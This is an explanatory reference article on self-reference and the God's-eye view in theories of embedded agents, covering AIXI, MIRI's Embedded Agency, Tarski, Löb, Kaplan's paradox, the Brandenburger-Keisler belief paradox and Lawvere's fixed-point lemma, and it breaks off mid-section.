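# Self-reference and the God's-eye view in theories of embedded agents

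## What is the God's-eye-view assumption?

A God's-eye view is a description of the whole world, including its agents, as if from outside it. Most theories of rational agents adopt one. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an animal, or a robot. The standard theory separates the agent from its environment, and the theorist who describes how they interact is part of neither.

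Real agents do not observe the world from outside it. An economist who publishes a forecast, for example, can move the market it describes. An embedded agent is part of the environment it models and acts on. A complete model of that environment would have to include the agent and the model itself. This is self-reference, which occurs whenever a sentence, program, belief or model is about itself, directly or through a loop. Some of the best-known paradoxes in logic depend on self-reference. Whether those paradoxes are a reason to abandon the God's-eye view depends partly on what the phrase means, and it has at least three meanings.

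### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws the contrast with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He may not know which game he is playing, but he can hold every possible game in his head in full and work out how each would respond to given inputs. Nothing in the game can change how he reasons, so he never has to think about himself and can treat himself as an indivisible atom.

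Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change, so she has no function to feed inputs into, and her own decision is a fact about her environment. She will take exactly one action, and Demski and Garrabrant find it unclear what it means for her to "choose" one that is better than the rest. She is also smaller than the world, so the usual account of learning fails for her. In that account, a Bayesian reasoner starts with a large collection of possible environments and rules out those that the observations contradict. Emmy cannot store even one of these environments in accurate detail. Since she is made of the same stuff as everything around her, she can also alter herself, for better or worse.

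Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic. Others call them Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Demski and Garrabrant say embedded agents, by contrast, lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and have parts similar to the environment's. They warn against treating these traits as separate. For example, an environment much larger than the agent might contain copies of it, which would make it unclear where the agent's output channel ends.

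A reader of the forum version of *Embedded Agency* objected to the point about size, arguing that many fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves, so a part can in principle mirror a larger whole in every detail. Another reader answered that this requires infinitely many points, while a real computer has finitely many states. That answer seems right about exact, state-by-state copies, but it does not rule out a compressed description, since a short program can generate a very large world.

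### AIXI

The formal counterpart of Alexei is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version in one line. Split in two for easier reading, it is:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m)\, W$$

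$$W := \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,e_1..e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $k$ is the current cycle of interaction and $m$ is the last one, the end of the agent's life.
- $a_k$ is the agent's action in cycle $k$. The environment answers with an observation (a camera image, say) and a numerical reward $r_k$; $e_k$ stands for the two together.
- $q$ is a computer program, and each $q$ is one hypothesis about the environment. $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits.
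- $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition under the last sum picks out the programs that, given the actions $a_1..a_m$, output exactly the observations and rewards $e_1..e_m$.
- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of the hypothesis before any evidence comes in. Each extra bit of length halves it. $W$ is the combined weight of all the programs that fit.
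- The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs are the planning. AIXI takes the best action, averages over what the environment might return, takes the best next action in each case, and so on to cycle $m$. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the action itself and not its value.

The weights are known as Solomonoff's prior. If we choose each bit of the universal machine's program by flipping a coin, $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the probability that the flips produce $q$.

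For example, suppose that only two programs still fit everything AIXI has seen, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. AIXI can press one of two buttons each cycle. The left button gives a reward of 1 under both programs, while the right button gives 0 under the shorter program and 4 under the longer. With one cycle to go, AIXI presses left, because left has an expected reward of 1 and right has 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. With two cycles to go, it presses right first, because this reveals which program is true and lets it press the better button in the second cycle. The expected total is then 0.8 × (0 + 1) + 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, compared with 2 for pressing left twice. The alternation of $\max$ and $\sum$ in the formula therefore produces exploration without a separate rule for it.

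AIXI stands outside its world in two ways. First, its actions enter $U(q, a_1..a_m)$ as an argument. The program $q$ computes how the environment responds to an action, but it doesn't have to compute where the action comes from. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, by Demski and Garrabrant, compares this to an environment with a slot that the agent fits into.

The other way concerns computability. The last sum runs over all programs, and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce the required output, so no program can carry out AIXI's calculation. Hutter calls AIXI "only limit-computable", meaning that a program could print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, with no signal that it has settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) concludes that AIXI in its default form is not even limit-computable, though an agent that only has to come within a small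 margin ε of the best expected reward is limit-computable. On either account AIXI is not a program, while every hypothesis $q$ is, so AIXI appears in none of its own hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent as "a more powerful sort of stuff" than the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that, as a consequence, the theorem that guarantees convergence to correct predictions no longer applies if the true environment contains other AIXI agents.

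Hutter's introduction to AIXI, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, names only one assumption about the environment, that it is sampled from a computable distribution. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also lists a computable environment among AIXI's core assumptions. MIRI disagrees that AIXI assumes this, at least for prediction. The agent can be seen as treating each program as an expert and weighing its predictions by its track record. Over any length of time, the agent's accumulated prediction error (on a logarithmic scale) exceeds that of expert $q$ by at most $\ell(q)$ bits, whether or not any expert is right about the world.

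For action, however, MIRI concedes that the existing optimality results require the true environment to be among the hypotheses, an assumption called realizability. One result is that AIXI earns the highest expected reward when the environment is drawn from Solomonoff's prior. MIRI describes this as close to trivial because it nearly restates AIXI's definition. Another result covers environments that behave like some stochastic Turing machine (a computer with access to coin flips), but it applies to a variant of AIXI that randomises its actions.

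It would be easy to take all this as the familiar complaint that AIXI is too expensive to run. MIRI explicitly declines to make that complaint, on the grounds that a theorist may learn a lot from a model nobody could run. Its worry is that AIXI defines rationality by means of an agent far bigger than the world it has to learn about. If so, a cheaper approximation of AIXI would inherit the problem. (Hutter himself describes AIXI as an agent "embedded" in an unknown environment. He means only that the two interact, so by the usage of Demski and Garrabrant his agent is not embedded at all.)

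### Nagel's view from nowhere and Putnam's God's Eye

Philosophers debated the outside view well before anyone wrote about embedded agents. Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) starts from the human capacity to consider the world from a vantage point that is "nowhere in particular", while each person remains someone in particular. Williams's review of the book, *A Passion for the Beyond*, quotes its statement of the central problem: how to reconcile the standpoint of "a particular person inside the world" with an objective account that covers both the person and the standpoint. Nagel's earlier *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979) explains that a thinker becomes more objective by stepping back from a view and forming a new conception of that view and its relation to the world. This process goes furthest in physics. People first notice that their perceptions come from the action of things on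 their bodies. They then see that the same things also act on other objects and would exist with nobody there to perceive them. Finally, they try to conceive of those things apart from how they appear to anyone. This leaves a "centerless" world with no privileged position in it. Nagel values this method highly and thinks it can extend even to minds, but he holds that any objective conception will remain incomplete because points of view are themselves part of reality.

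The other phrase comes from Hilary Putnam, who applies it to a position he calls metaphysical realism in *Two philosophical perspectives*, a chapter of his book *Reason, Truth and History* (Putnam, 1981). On this position, the world contains a definite collection of objects that exist whatever anyone thinks, only one description of it can be both complete and true, and a statement or thought is true if it corresponds to things outside the mind. Putnam calls this outlook externalist because those who hold it prefer to consider things from "a God's Eye point of view". He defends an internalist perspective, on which asking what objects the world consists of makes sense only within some theory or description. Many internalists, though not all, add that more than one description of the world can be true.

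### Three senses of the outside view

Nagel and Putnam were writing about reality and knowledge, while AIXI is a piece of mathematics. MIRI's text on world-models connects the two discussions near its end. It considers an agent that separately represents its own introspective knowledge, a set of hypotheses about what the universe is like, and a link between the two. MIRI notes that Nagel would say this involves "views from nowhere", because each hypothesis posits a world as if seen from outside, and adds that this is "perhaps a strange thing to do". This remark is about the agent's beliefs. It does not address the theorist who describes the agent, or whether reality has a single complete description. This reference gives these separate matters separate names below, using its own division, which is not standard in the literature.

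The modeller's outside view is the position of a theorist who describes an agent and its environment but is part of neither. Hutter takes this view when he defines AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant also take it when they describe Emmy's situation, although Emmy herself is inside her world. A theorist can therefore take a God's-eye view in this sense without assuming that agents are dualistic.

An agent has outside hypotheses when its own hypotheses describe complete worlds as if from outside. A clear example would be a hypothesis that gives the whole physical history of the universe, every particle at every moment, without indicating where the agent is. An agent with such a hypothesis also needs a bridge hypothesis, a rule that links the physical description to what the agent observes and does. AIXI is a less clear example, because each program $q$ already takes the agent's actions as input and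 outputs the agent's observations.

Viewpoint-free reality is the metaphysical claim that one complete description of the world is true independently of any viewpoint. This claim is Putnam's main target. A theorist can build models from the outside without believing it.

Nagel comes close to recommending outside hypotheses for human thinkers, since he thinks that people can and should form conceptions of the world from outside, with themselves among its contents. But he denies that any such conception captures everything, so he rejects viewpoint-free reality, at least as a claim about one complete description. He is still a realist about a world that exists independently of anyone's view of it, so he also differs somewhat from Putnam. An argument against one sense of the God's-eye view may therefore not apply to the others, and anyone who claims that self-reference refutes the outside view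 has to specify which sense it refutes.

### The logic of self-reference

Five results from logic and computer science recur in the study of embedded agents. The oldest is the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true." If it is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it is true. The contradiction arises because the sentence both refers to itself and denies its own truth. "This sentence has five words" also refers to itself, but it is true and leads to no contradiction.

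MIRI gives a version that doesn't involve sentences. Someone wants to map the final route of a road that is still being built, but the construction crew will see the map and deliberately build a different route. If the road can go either north or south, a map showing the northern route leads the crew to build the southern one, and vice versa. No map is a fixed point, meaning one that stays true after the crew sees it. If the crew followed the map instead, the route would still depend on the map, but both maps would be fixed points, so the mapmaker would have two right answers.

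Formal languages have no word "this", so it may seem that they could not express the liar at all. The diagonal lemma shows how they can come close. Logicians assign each sentence a code number, which lets statements about numbers double as statements about sentences. Take a formal system $T$ that includes basic arithmetic, and any property $F$ that its language can express. The lemma guarantees a sentence $S$ for which

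$$T \text{ proves } S \leftrightarrow F(\ulcorner S \urcorner),$$

where $\ulcorner S \urcorner$ is the code number of $S$. In effect, $S$ is equivalent to the claim that $S$ itself has the property $F$. If $F$ is "is an even number", the lemma yields a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own code number is even, which is harmless. If $F$ is "is not the code of a sentence provable in $T$", it yields the sentence that Kurt Gödel used to prove his first incompleteness theorem: a consistent $T$ cannot prove it, and it is true for just that reason.

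Kleene's recursion theorem does the same for programs. For any computable procedure $g$ that takes a program and an input, there is a program $p$ that gives the same result as $g(p, y)$ on every input $y$. A programmer can therefore always include the instruction "obtain my own source code" and then do anything computable with the result. For example, a program can print the length of its own text. This bears on the worry about fitting an agent inside its own head, because a program can easily obtain a full description of itself, though working out what the description implies may be far harder.

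The theorem also lets us build a program analogous to the liar paradox. Suppose someone claims to have a program $D$ that answers 0 or 1 when given any program, and that correctly predicts the output of every program that outputs 0 or 1. We can write a program that obtains its own source code, runs $D$ on it, and outputs the opposite of $D$'s prediction, so $D$ is wrong about that program. This is a diagonal argument, a proof that builds an object that differs from every item on a list or does the opposite of what someone predicts of it.

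Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth follows from applying the diagonal lemma to truth. Suppose the language of arithmetic contained a formula True(x) that held of exactly the code numbers of its true sentences. Applying the lemma to "not True" would then give a sentence $L$ equivalent to $\neg\text{True}(\ulcorner L \urcorner)$. This is a formal version of the liar sentence, true exactly when it is not true, so the language of arithmetic can contain no such formula. It can still define truth for narrower classes of sentences, such as equations of the form $a + b = c$, because checking one takes only a calculation. To define truth for the whole language, Tarski used a richer language, called a metalanguage, that treats the first as its object. A logician who does this takes an outside view of the object language, but the metalanguage cannot define its own truth either.

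The last result, Löb's theorem, concerns proof. One might expect a trustworthy formal system to be able to prove, of any sentence $P$, "if $P$ is provable, then $P$". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a sufficiently strong system, such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers), proves this only for those $P$ that it already proves outright. In the notation of Demski and Garrabrant, where $\Box X$ means "$X$ is provable",

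$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P.$$

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when $P$ is "0 = 1". Proving "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that the system never proves 0 = 1, meaning that it is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this would also prove 0 = 1, so a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

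Löb's theorem limits how far an agent that acts on proofs can trust its own reasoning in advance. The agent might want to adopt the general principle that whatever it proves tomorrow will be true, but if it reasons within a consistent system to which the theorem applies, it cannot prove that principle today. The theorem can also lead to bad choices. Demski and Garrabrant use it to construct an agent that takes five dollars when it could have had ten, because it has a valid proof that taking the ten would yield nothing.

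## Does a modeller outside the world run into contradictions?

The agent that takes five dollars goes wrong because it reasons about itself. A theorist proving what that agent will do is better placed, because she can work in a stronger system than the agent does. Tarski's work on truth explains why a modeller is usually safe from the paradoxes of self-reference when her language is stronger than any available to the agents she models.

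### Languages and oracles in levels

By Tarski's theorem, the language of arithmetic, $L_0$, cannot define truth for all its own sentences. We can add a new predicate, $\text{True}_0$, that holds of exactly the true sentences of $L_0$, which gives a larger language, $L_1$. Adding a predicate $\text{True}_1$ for the true sentences of $L_1$ gives $L_2$, and so on without end. The diagonal lemma still works in $L_1$, so $L_1$ contains a sentence $S$ equivalent to "$S$ is not a true sentence of $L_0$". $S$ contains the predicate $\text{True}_0$, so it does not belong to $L_0$ and cannot be a true sentence of $L_0$. $S$ is therefore true, and unlike the liar sentence, it does not lead to a contradiction.

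Computer science has a matching hierarchy. Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Now imagine a machine with an oracle, a component that answers every such question about ordinary programs correctly in one step. This machine settles halting for ordinary programs, but no machine with the same oracle settles halting for all machines that have it, because Turing's diagonal argument applies to them too. For that we need a stronger oracle, which again cannot answer every question about the machines that use it. (The two ladders do not line up rung for rung. A halting oracle decides the arithmetical sentences that contain a single unbounded "for every" or "there is", and each further oracle copes with one more alternation of the two. Truth for the whole of arithmetic lies above all of these finite levels.)

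The ladder blocks the argument against the predictor $D$, which relied on a program that runs $D$ on itself and does the opposite of what $D$ predicts. If $D$ is an oracle machine and the programs it predicts are ordinary ones, none of them can run $D$, so that program cannot exist. The contradiction can arise again if the modeller shows an agent the prediction about it.

AIXI has the same protection. A machine with a halting oracle can carry out any limit-computable calculation, so AIXI's approximate version is one level above the programs that serve as its hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant object that such an agent cannot model its equals, which is a problem when its world contains them. (Reflective oracles, which answer questions about machines with the same oracle, avoid this problem by randomising some answers.) The limitation matters much less to a theorist, since she usually has no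 wish to put herself in the model. There is no highest level, so she is outside only relative to the agents she describes, which is all she needs.

That defence depends on the modeller being able to say things about the agents that the agents cannot think. Philosophers and game theorists have sometimes wanted models in which the agents can think everything the modeller can say. Those models can fail even when no agent in them builds a machine or sees a forecast.

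### Kaplan's problem

Logicians who study necessity, knowledge and belief once tried to treat these as predicates of sentences, as Tarski had treated truth. In the early 1960s, Richard Montague and David Kaplan found contradictions in that approach. Lindström explains in *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* that these results generalise Tarski's theorem. Possible-worlds semantics seemed to avoid the contradictions. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and the theory represents a proposition by the set of worlds in which it is true. From the mid-1970s, however, Kaplan argued that this framework has its own paradox, and he published the argument in *A Problem in Possible Worlds Semantics* (1995).

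Suppose a model has two worlds, one rainy and one dry. If propositions are sets of worlds, there are four of them: that it is raining, that it is dry, one true in both worlds, and one true in neither. Suppose also that a thinker in the model could be thinking any one of these propositions, and nothing else, at noon. Each proposition then needs a different world in which it is his only thought, so the model needs at least four worlds, but it has two. Adding worlds makes the shortage worse, since four worlds give sixteen propositions and $n$ worlds give $2^n$.

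We can even find a proposition that the thinker never thinks. Suppose he thinks "it is dry" in the rainy world and "it is raining" in the dry one. He is mistaken in both worlds, so the proposition that he is mistaken is true in both, but he doesn't think it in either.

Infinitely many worlds do not help. Cantor's theorem says that a set always has more subsets than members, and its proof uses the same kind of missing proposition. Suppose that every proposition $p$ has its own world $w_p$, in which the thinker thinks $p$ and nothing else. Let $d$ be the set of those worlds $w_p$ at which $p$ is false:

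$$d = \{\,w_p : w_p \notin p\,\}.$$

Since $d$ is a set of worlds, it is also a proposition, and it has its own world $w_d$, where the thinker's only thought is $d$. If $d$ is true at $w_d$, then $w_d$ is one of the worlds where the thinker's only thought is false, so $d$ is false at $w_d$. If $d$ is false at $w_d$, then $w_d$ meets the condition for belonging to $d$, so $d$ is true there. Either way we have a contradiction.

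Lindström calls the assumption that every proposition could be someone's only thought the principle of plenitude. Kaplan does not insist that it is true, since there may be deep metaphysical reasons why a given thinker could never think certain things. He objects that possible-worlds semantics rules out the principle by a counting argument, when logic alone should not settle the matter.

Lindström points out that Kaplan's argument requires only that there be at least one proposition for each set of worlds. It therefore doesn't depend on the crude idea that propositions are just sets of worlds, which makes all necessary truths, from "2 + 2 = 4" to a hard theorem, one proposition. Drawing finer distinctions doesn't block the argument, because it can only add propositions. Lenta (2024), in *The Hyperintensional Variant of Kaplan's Paradox*, discusses a version that arises when logicians add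 impossible worlds to draw those distinctions. He considers giving up sets or giving up worlds, both much bigger changes than adjusting the theory of thought.

Coarse propositions do help with Bertrand Russell and John Myhill's related paradox. For any set of propositions, there is the proposition that every proposition belongs to that set. If different sets always gave different propositions, there would be at least as many propositions as sets of propositions, which contradicts Cantor's theorem. According to *Predicativity, the Russell-Myhill Paradox, and Church's Intensional Logic* (2015), the possible-worlds tradition avoids the paradox by denying either that propositions are so fine-grained or that they count as objects in the required way. Neither denial solves Kaplan's problem.

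David Lewis answered Kaplan by rejecting plenitude. He held that a thinker can have only some propositions as the content of a thought. This seems easy to accept for embedded agents, because an agent with finitely many states has finitely many possible thoughts and so cannot think every proposition about a large world. But one of the unthinkable propositions looks easy to think. Suppose the sentence "Nothing I am thinking is true" expresses a proposition $\lambda$. If a thinker could think $\lambda$ and nothing else, then in that situation $\lambda$ would be true exactly when it was not true. This version of the liar doesn't depend on counting sets of worlds. Lewis would have to add that nobody can have $\lambda$ as an only thought, or that the sentence expresses no proposition.

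Kaplan prefers to rank propositions in levels, an idea that goes back to Russell. A proposition about all propositions of level $n$ belongs to a higher level, so "Every level-0 proposition that I am thinking is false" does not apply to itself. This is much like Tarski's hierarchy of languages, applied to thoughts instead of sentences. Lindström says that the ranking severely complicates both the grammar and the model theory. It also gives up ordinary generality, because someone who suspects that some of his beliefs are false, whatever their level, has no proposition that expresses this suspicion.

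Lindström instead lets context fix which propositions "all propositions" covers. Suppose a tomb has a single inscription, "Every proposition on this tomb is false." He concludes that the proposition it expresses lies outside the range of its own word "every". No proposition within that range is then on the tomb, so the inscription is true for lack of counterexamples. In another world with a wider range, a thinker could have that proposition as his only thought, so a form of plenitude survives. But absolute generality is lost, since a visitor who speaks in the same context cannot truly say "There is a true proposition on the tomb." The counting argument also still applies to the whole model. The thinker has at most one only thought in each world, so some sets of worlds are not his only thought in any world, and to that extent Lindström concedes Lewis's point.

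### What Ann believes about Bob

The thinker in Kaplan's problem has thoughts about worlds that include his own thinking. Game theorists reach a similar contradiction with two people who think only about each other. To predict play in a game, a theorist often has to say what each player believes, what each believes the other believes, and so on. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, ask whether one model can contain every belief that two players might hold about each other. They start from the sentence

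> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Bob's assumption here is his strongest belief about Ann, the one that implies all his others. Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes just that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then in her view Bob's assumption is correct, so she does not believe it is wrong. If she does not believe it is wrong, then in her view Bob credits her with a belief she lacks, so his assumption is wrong, and she does believe it is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

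This version relies on Ann's beliefs about her own beliefs and on the loaded word "wrong". The formal version uses neither. A belief model gives Ann a set of possible states, written $x$, and Bob a set of possible states, written $y$. The relation $P^a(x,y)$ means that Ann in state $x$ considers Bob's state $y$ possible, and $P^b(y,x)$ is the same for Bob. Every state considers at least one state of the other player possible. Ann believes a statement about Bob if it holds in every state of his that she considers possible. She assumes it if it holds in all of those states and in no others. In place of "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong", Brandenburger and Keisler put

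$$D(x) := \forall y\,[P^a(x,y) \rightarrow \neg P^b(y,x)].$$

In words, every Bob that Ann considers possible rules out the state that Ann is actually in. Now suppose that Ann, in some state $x_0$, believes that Bob assumes $D$. The contradiction takes a few steps:

- Suppose $D(x_0)$ holds. Ann considers some state $y_0$ of Bob's possible, and by $D(x_0)$ Bob in $y_0$ rules out $x_0$. But Bob in $y_0$ assumes $D$, so he considers possible every state of Ann's that satisfies $D$. Since $x_0$ satisfies $D$, he considers $x_0$ possible after all.
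- Suppose $D(x_0)$ fails. Then Ann considers possible some $y_0$ in which Bob considers $x_0$ possible. Since Bob in $y_0$ assumes $D$, every state that he considers possible satisfies $D$. So $D(x_0)$ holds after all.

So no state of Ann's can contain this belief. This leads to the main theorem, that no belief model is complete for its own first-order language, which has "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". A model is complete for a language if, for every statement about one player that the language can express and that holds in at least one state, some state of the other player assumes it. Suppose a model were complete for its own first-order language. A separate lemma shows that $D$ would then hold in some state of Ann's, so by completeness some state of Bob's would assume $D$. "Bob assumes $D$" would then be a statement about Bob that holds in at least one state, so some state of Ann's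 would have to assume it, and hence believe it, which we have already ruled out.

Counting gives a weaker result. Brandenburger and Keisler describe a small model of the game Matching Pennies, in which each player has two strategies and two types, where a type fixes a player's beliefs. Each player therefore has four states, which form fifteen nonempty sets that the other player could assume, but the other player's two types assume only two of them. Counting can't prove the theorem for infinite models, because a first-order language may define only countably many sets, and an infinite model has enough states for those. The theorem therefore needs the diagonal argument, which also shows that in every model the missing belief concerns at least one of six short statements. The first two are the trivially true statement and "Bob rules out nothing", and the last two are "Ann believes that Bob's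 assumption is wrong" and "Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong".

*The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) traces the problem with Ann's sentence to a diagonal argument like Russell's, after considering whether the sentence is merely odd, like G. E. Moore's "It is raining, but I don't believe it", which may well be true but which nobody can sensibly believe. Banning statements that refer to themselves would not be enough, since *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (2016) offers a variant without self-reference.

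Two restrictions remove the contradiction. One replaces "assumes" with "believes" in the definition of completeness. A player who considers exactly one state of the other possible believes everything that is true in it, so a modeller can easily make every possible statement believable. The other restriction requires completeness in only one direction: Ann must be able to assume everything about Bob, but Bob need not be able to assume everything about Ann. We can then give Ann one type for each nonempty set of Bob's states, and the model is consistent. Ann's position relative to Bob is then roughly that of an outside modeller.

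Brandenburger and Keisler argue that because game theorists describe players in first-order logic, it seems arbitrary to deny the players the same tool. If the players have it, there are statements they can think about but cannot assume, so the model of them is incomplete. But it is still a consistent description from the outside.

 The theorem limits what a modeller can put into a model, and a contradiction follows only if she insists on completeness as well.

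Some game theorists have reason to insist on a complete model. Brandenburger and Keisler mention two analyses that need one to derive standard predictions about play from the players' rationality and their beliefs about each other's rationality. To provide a complete model, Brandenburger and Keisler remove "not" from the players' language. They keep "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes", and prove that complete models then exist. The players can still express that Ann considers possible a Bob who considers her actual state possible, but they cannot express the denial, $D$. The modeller can, so her language is again more expressive than theirs.

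### Universal type spaces

Most game theorists describe beliefs with probabilities, and they had a positive result long before this paradox. Following John Harsanyi, they give each player a type, which settles the player's beliefs about the facts of the game, about the other players' beliefs, and so on up. In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a universal type space, which contains every coherent hierarchy of such beliefs. With two players and a set $S$ of possible facts, its central property is

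$$T^a \cong \Delta(S \times T^b),$$

where $T^a$ and $T^b$ are the players' sets of types and $\Delta$ stands for the set of all probability distributions. Every distribution over the facts and Bob's types is the belief of exactly one type of Ann's, and the same holds with the players reversed.

This does not contradict Cantor's theorem, because a probability distribution assigns numbers only to measurable events, a restricted family of sets. For the numbers between 0 and 1, the usual measurable events are the sets we can build from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. There are as many of these sets as there are numbers, whereas the collection of all sets of numbers is larger. Mertens and Zamir also made topological assumptions, but Brandenburger and Keisler report that Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet later obtained a similar space without them. The restriction to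 measurable events matters more. Martin Meier proved that no such space exists if every set has to be measurable.

The players give up any degree of belief about the remaining sets. Those sets are usually too strange for this to matter, but the same repair has a more serious drawback in Kaplan's problem. Suppose that every measurable proposition could be the thinker's only thought. Then the proposition that he has exactly one thought and it is false cannot be measurable, so he can assign no probability to this simple statement about his own error. If it were measurable, it would be his only thought in some world, and the contradiction would return.

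Friedenberg and Keisler (2020) note that modern treatments assume a complete type structure, meaning one that contains all possible beliefs. *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (2023) points out that a structure may contain every belief about its own types and still lack some hierarchies of belief. To show that this matters, it cites Friedenberg and Keisler's theorem that, for a broad class of finite games, there is a complete structure with no state at which the players are rational and commonly believe each other to be rational.

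### Is there a set of all truths?

Kaplan's thinker and the two players are agents in a model, but the philosopher Patrick Grim leaves out the agents and applies Cantor's theorem to the complete description itself. In *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth*, he asks what logic implies for the possibility of omniscience. He supposes that there is a set $T$ of all truths. For each subset of $T$ there is a separate truth, for instance that a certain truth $t_1$ belongs to that subset, or that it does not. So there are at least as many truths as subsets of $T$. But $T$ has more subsets than members, so some truths are missing from $T$.

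For example, suppose $T$ contains only two truths, that snow is white and that grass is green. $T$ has four subsets, and for each one there is a truth about whether "snow is white" belongs to it. That gives four truths, but $T$ contains only two. Grim concludes that there is no set of all truths, and so no omniscient being, whose knowledge would form such a set. He also uses the argument against theories that define a possible world as a maximal set of propositions.

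Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, accepts that there may be no such set. He and Grim dispute what follows from this in *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim, 1993), a published exchange of letters. Plantinga argues that no set is needed, because we understand "Every proposition is either true or not true" as a claim about all propositions without first collecting them. On his view, an omniscient being would know, of every proposition, whether it is true.

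Grim has two answers. The first is that the standard account of "every" uses a set of things for the word to range over. The second is that he can restate the argument without sets. Take any property P that supposedly belongs to all truths and to nothing else. Suppose that some relation pairs each truth that has P with a property of such truths, leaving out none of these properties. One of them is the property of being a truth with P that lacks the property paired with it. The truth paired with this property would have it exactly when it does not, so no such relation exists. There are therefore more properties of these truths than there are truths with P. Since there is a distinct truth about each property, P does not belong to all truths.

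Plantinga replies that there is no such diagonal property. In one simple case it would be the property of not having oneself as a property, which Russell's paradox had already made suspect. When plausible claims lead to a contradiction, he would give up the least plausible, and he is far surer that some propositions are about all propositions than that this property exists. Grim finds this ad hoc, since Plantinga has no rule for which diagonal properties to reject. He adds that the problem returns even if the property doesn't exist, because the phrase describing the property still states a condition, and there is a truth about each condition too.

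Plantinga also argues that Grim's position is self-defeating, because "No proposition is about all propositions" is itself about all propositions. Grim suggests that he can offer the argument without asserting any conclusion, merely to show his opponents what their own beliefs imply. Plantinga answers that the premises have to be about all propositions too. If they were all true, they would imply that some of them did not exist, so they cannot all be true. Lembke (2012) considers this decisive. The objection does seem to stop Grim from stating his result in full generality, but it doesn't show which premise is false, and Plantinga admits that his way out has a drawback.

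Neither Grim nor Plantinga defends a set of all truths. If the one complete description that Putnam's metaphysical realist believes in is a set of propositions, Grim's argument rules it out without relying on any claim about viewpoints. A realist can follow Plantinga and speak of all truths without treating them as a single object, much as mathematicians speak of all sets although standard set theory has no set of all sets. She then has to give up the idea of a complete description that can itself be described, counted and divided into parts. Grim's argument doesn't affect a theorist who models a robot in a maze, because her model doesn't need the truths about every collection of truths.

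### The condition for a contradiction

These cases share a structure that the mathematician F. William Lawvere isolated in 1969. Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, present it as a lemma about fixed points. Let $X$ be a set of states and $V$ a set of truth values, and let $g(x,y)$ be the truth value that state $x$ assigns to state $y$. A state $x$ represents a predicate $p$ if $g(x,y) = p(y)$ for every $y$. The lemma states that if every predicate on $X$ has a state that represents it, then every function $\alpha$ from $V$ to $V$ has a fixed point.

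To prove it, define a predicate by $p(y) = \alpha(g(y,y))$, and let $x$ be a state that represents $p$. Then

$$p(x) = g(x,x) \quad\text{and}\quad p(x) = \alpha(g(x,x)), \quad\text{so}\quad p(x) = \alpha(p(x)).$$

Negation swaps true and false, so it has no fixed point. Therefore, if negation is available, some predicate on $X$ has no state that represents it. Cantor's theorem and Russell's paradox follow directly, and Abramsky and Zvesper list Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and the halting problem among the other applications.

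Abramsky and Zvesper also show how Ann and Bob fit into Lawvere's framework. Let $g(x,x')$ hold when Ann, in state $x$, considers possible some state of Bob's in which he considers her state $x'$ possible. If Ann in state $x$ believes that Bob assumes $p$, a predicate of Ann's states, then $x$ represents $p$ in Lawvere's sense, and Bob serves only as the link between them. The result extends to longer chains, in which one player believes that another believes, and so on, that the last one assumes something. They use the same framework to explain why languages without negation succeed. Every operation such a language can define on truth values is monotone, meaning that it never turns a truer input into a less true output, and monotone operations have fixed points under mild conditions.

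An outside model is inconsistent if its agents' states represent every predicate that the modeller can form about those states and her language contains an operation without a fixed point, such as negation. Few modellers would give up negation, so they need a predicate that they can state but that no agent's state represents. One such predicate is enough to block the contradiction.

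## Can an observer inside the world describe and predict all of it?

A modeller outside a model can say things about its agents that none of them can represent. An observer inside the world is in the same position as those agents, so he cannot represent everything about the world. How limited he is depends on whether he wants to describe the world or predict it.

### Fitting inside one's own head

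Demski and Garrabrant summarize the worry about describing the whole world from inside it: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." A complete model of the environment would have to include a self-model as big as the whole agent, which would leave no room for the rest of the world.

This assumes that a description is as big as the thing it describes. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can obtain its own source code, so the assumption is false for programs. The trick behind the theorem also works in English:

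> Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

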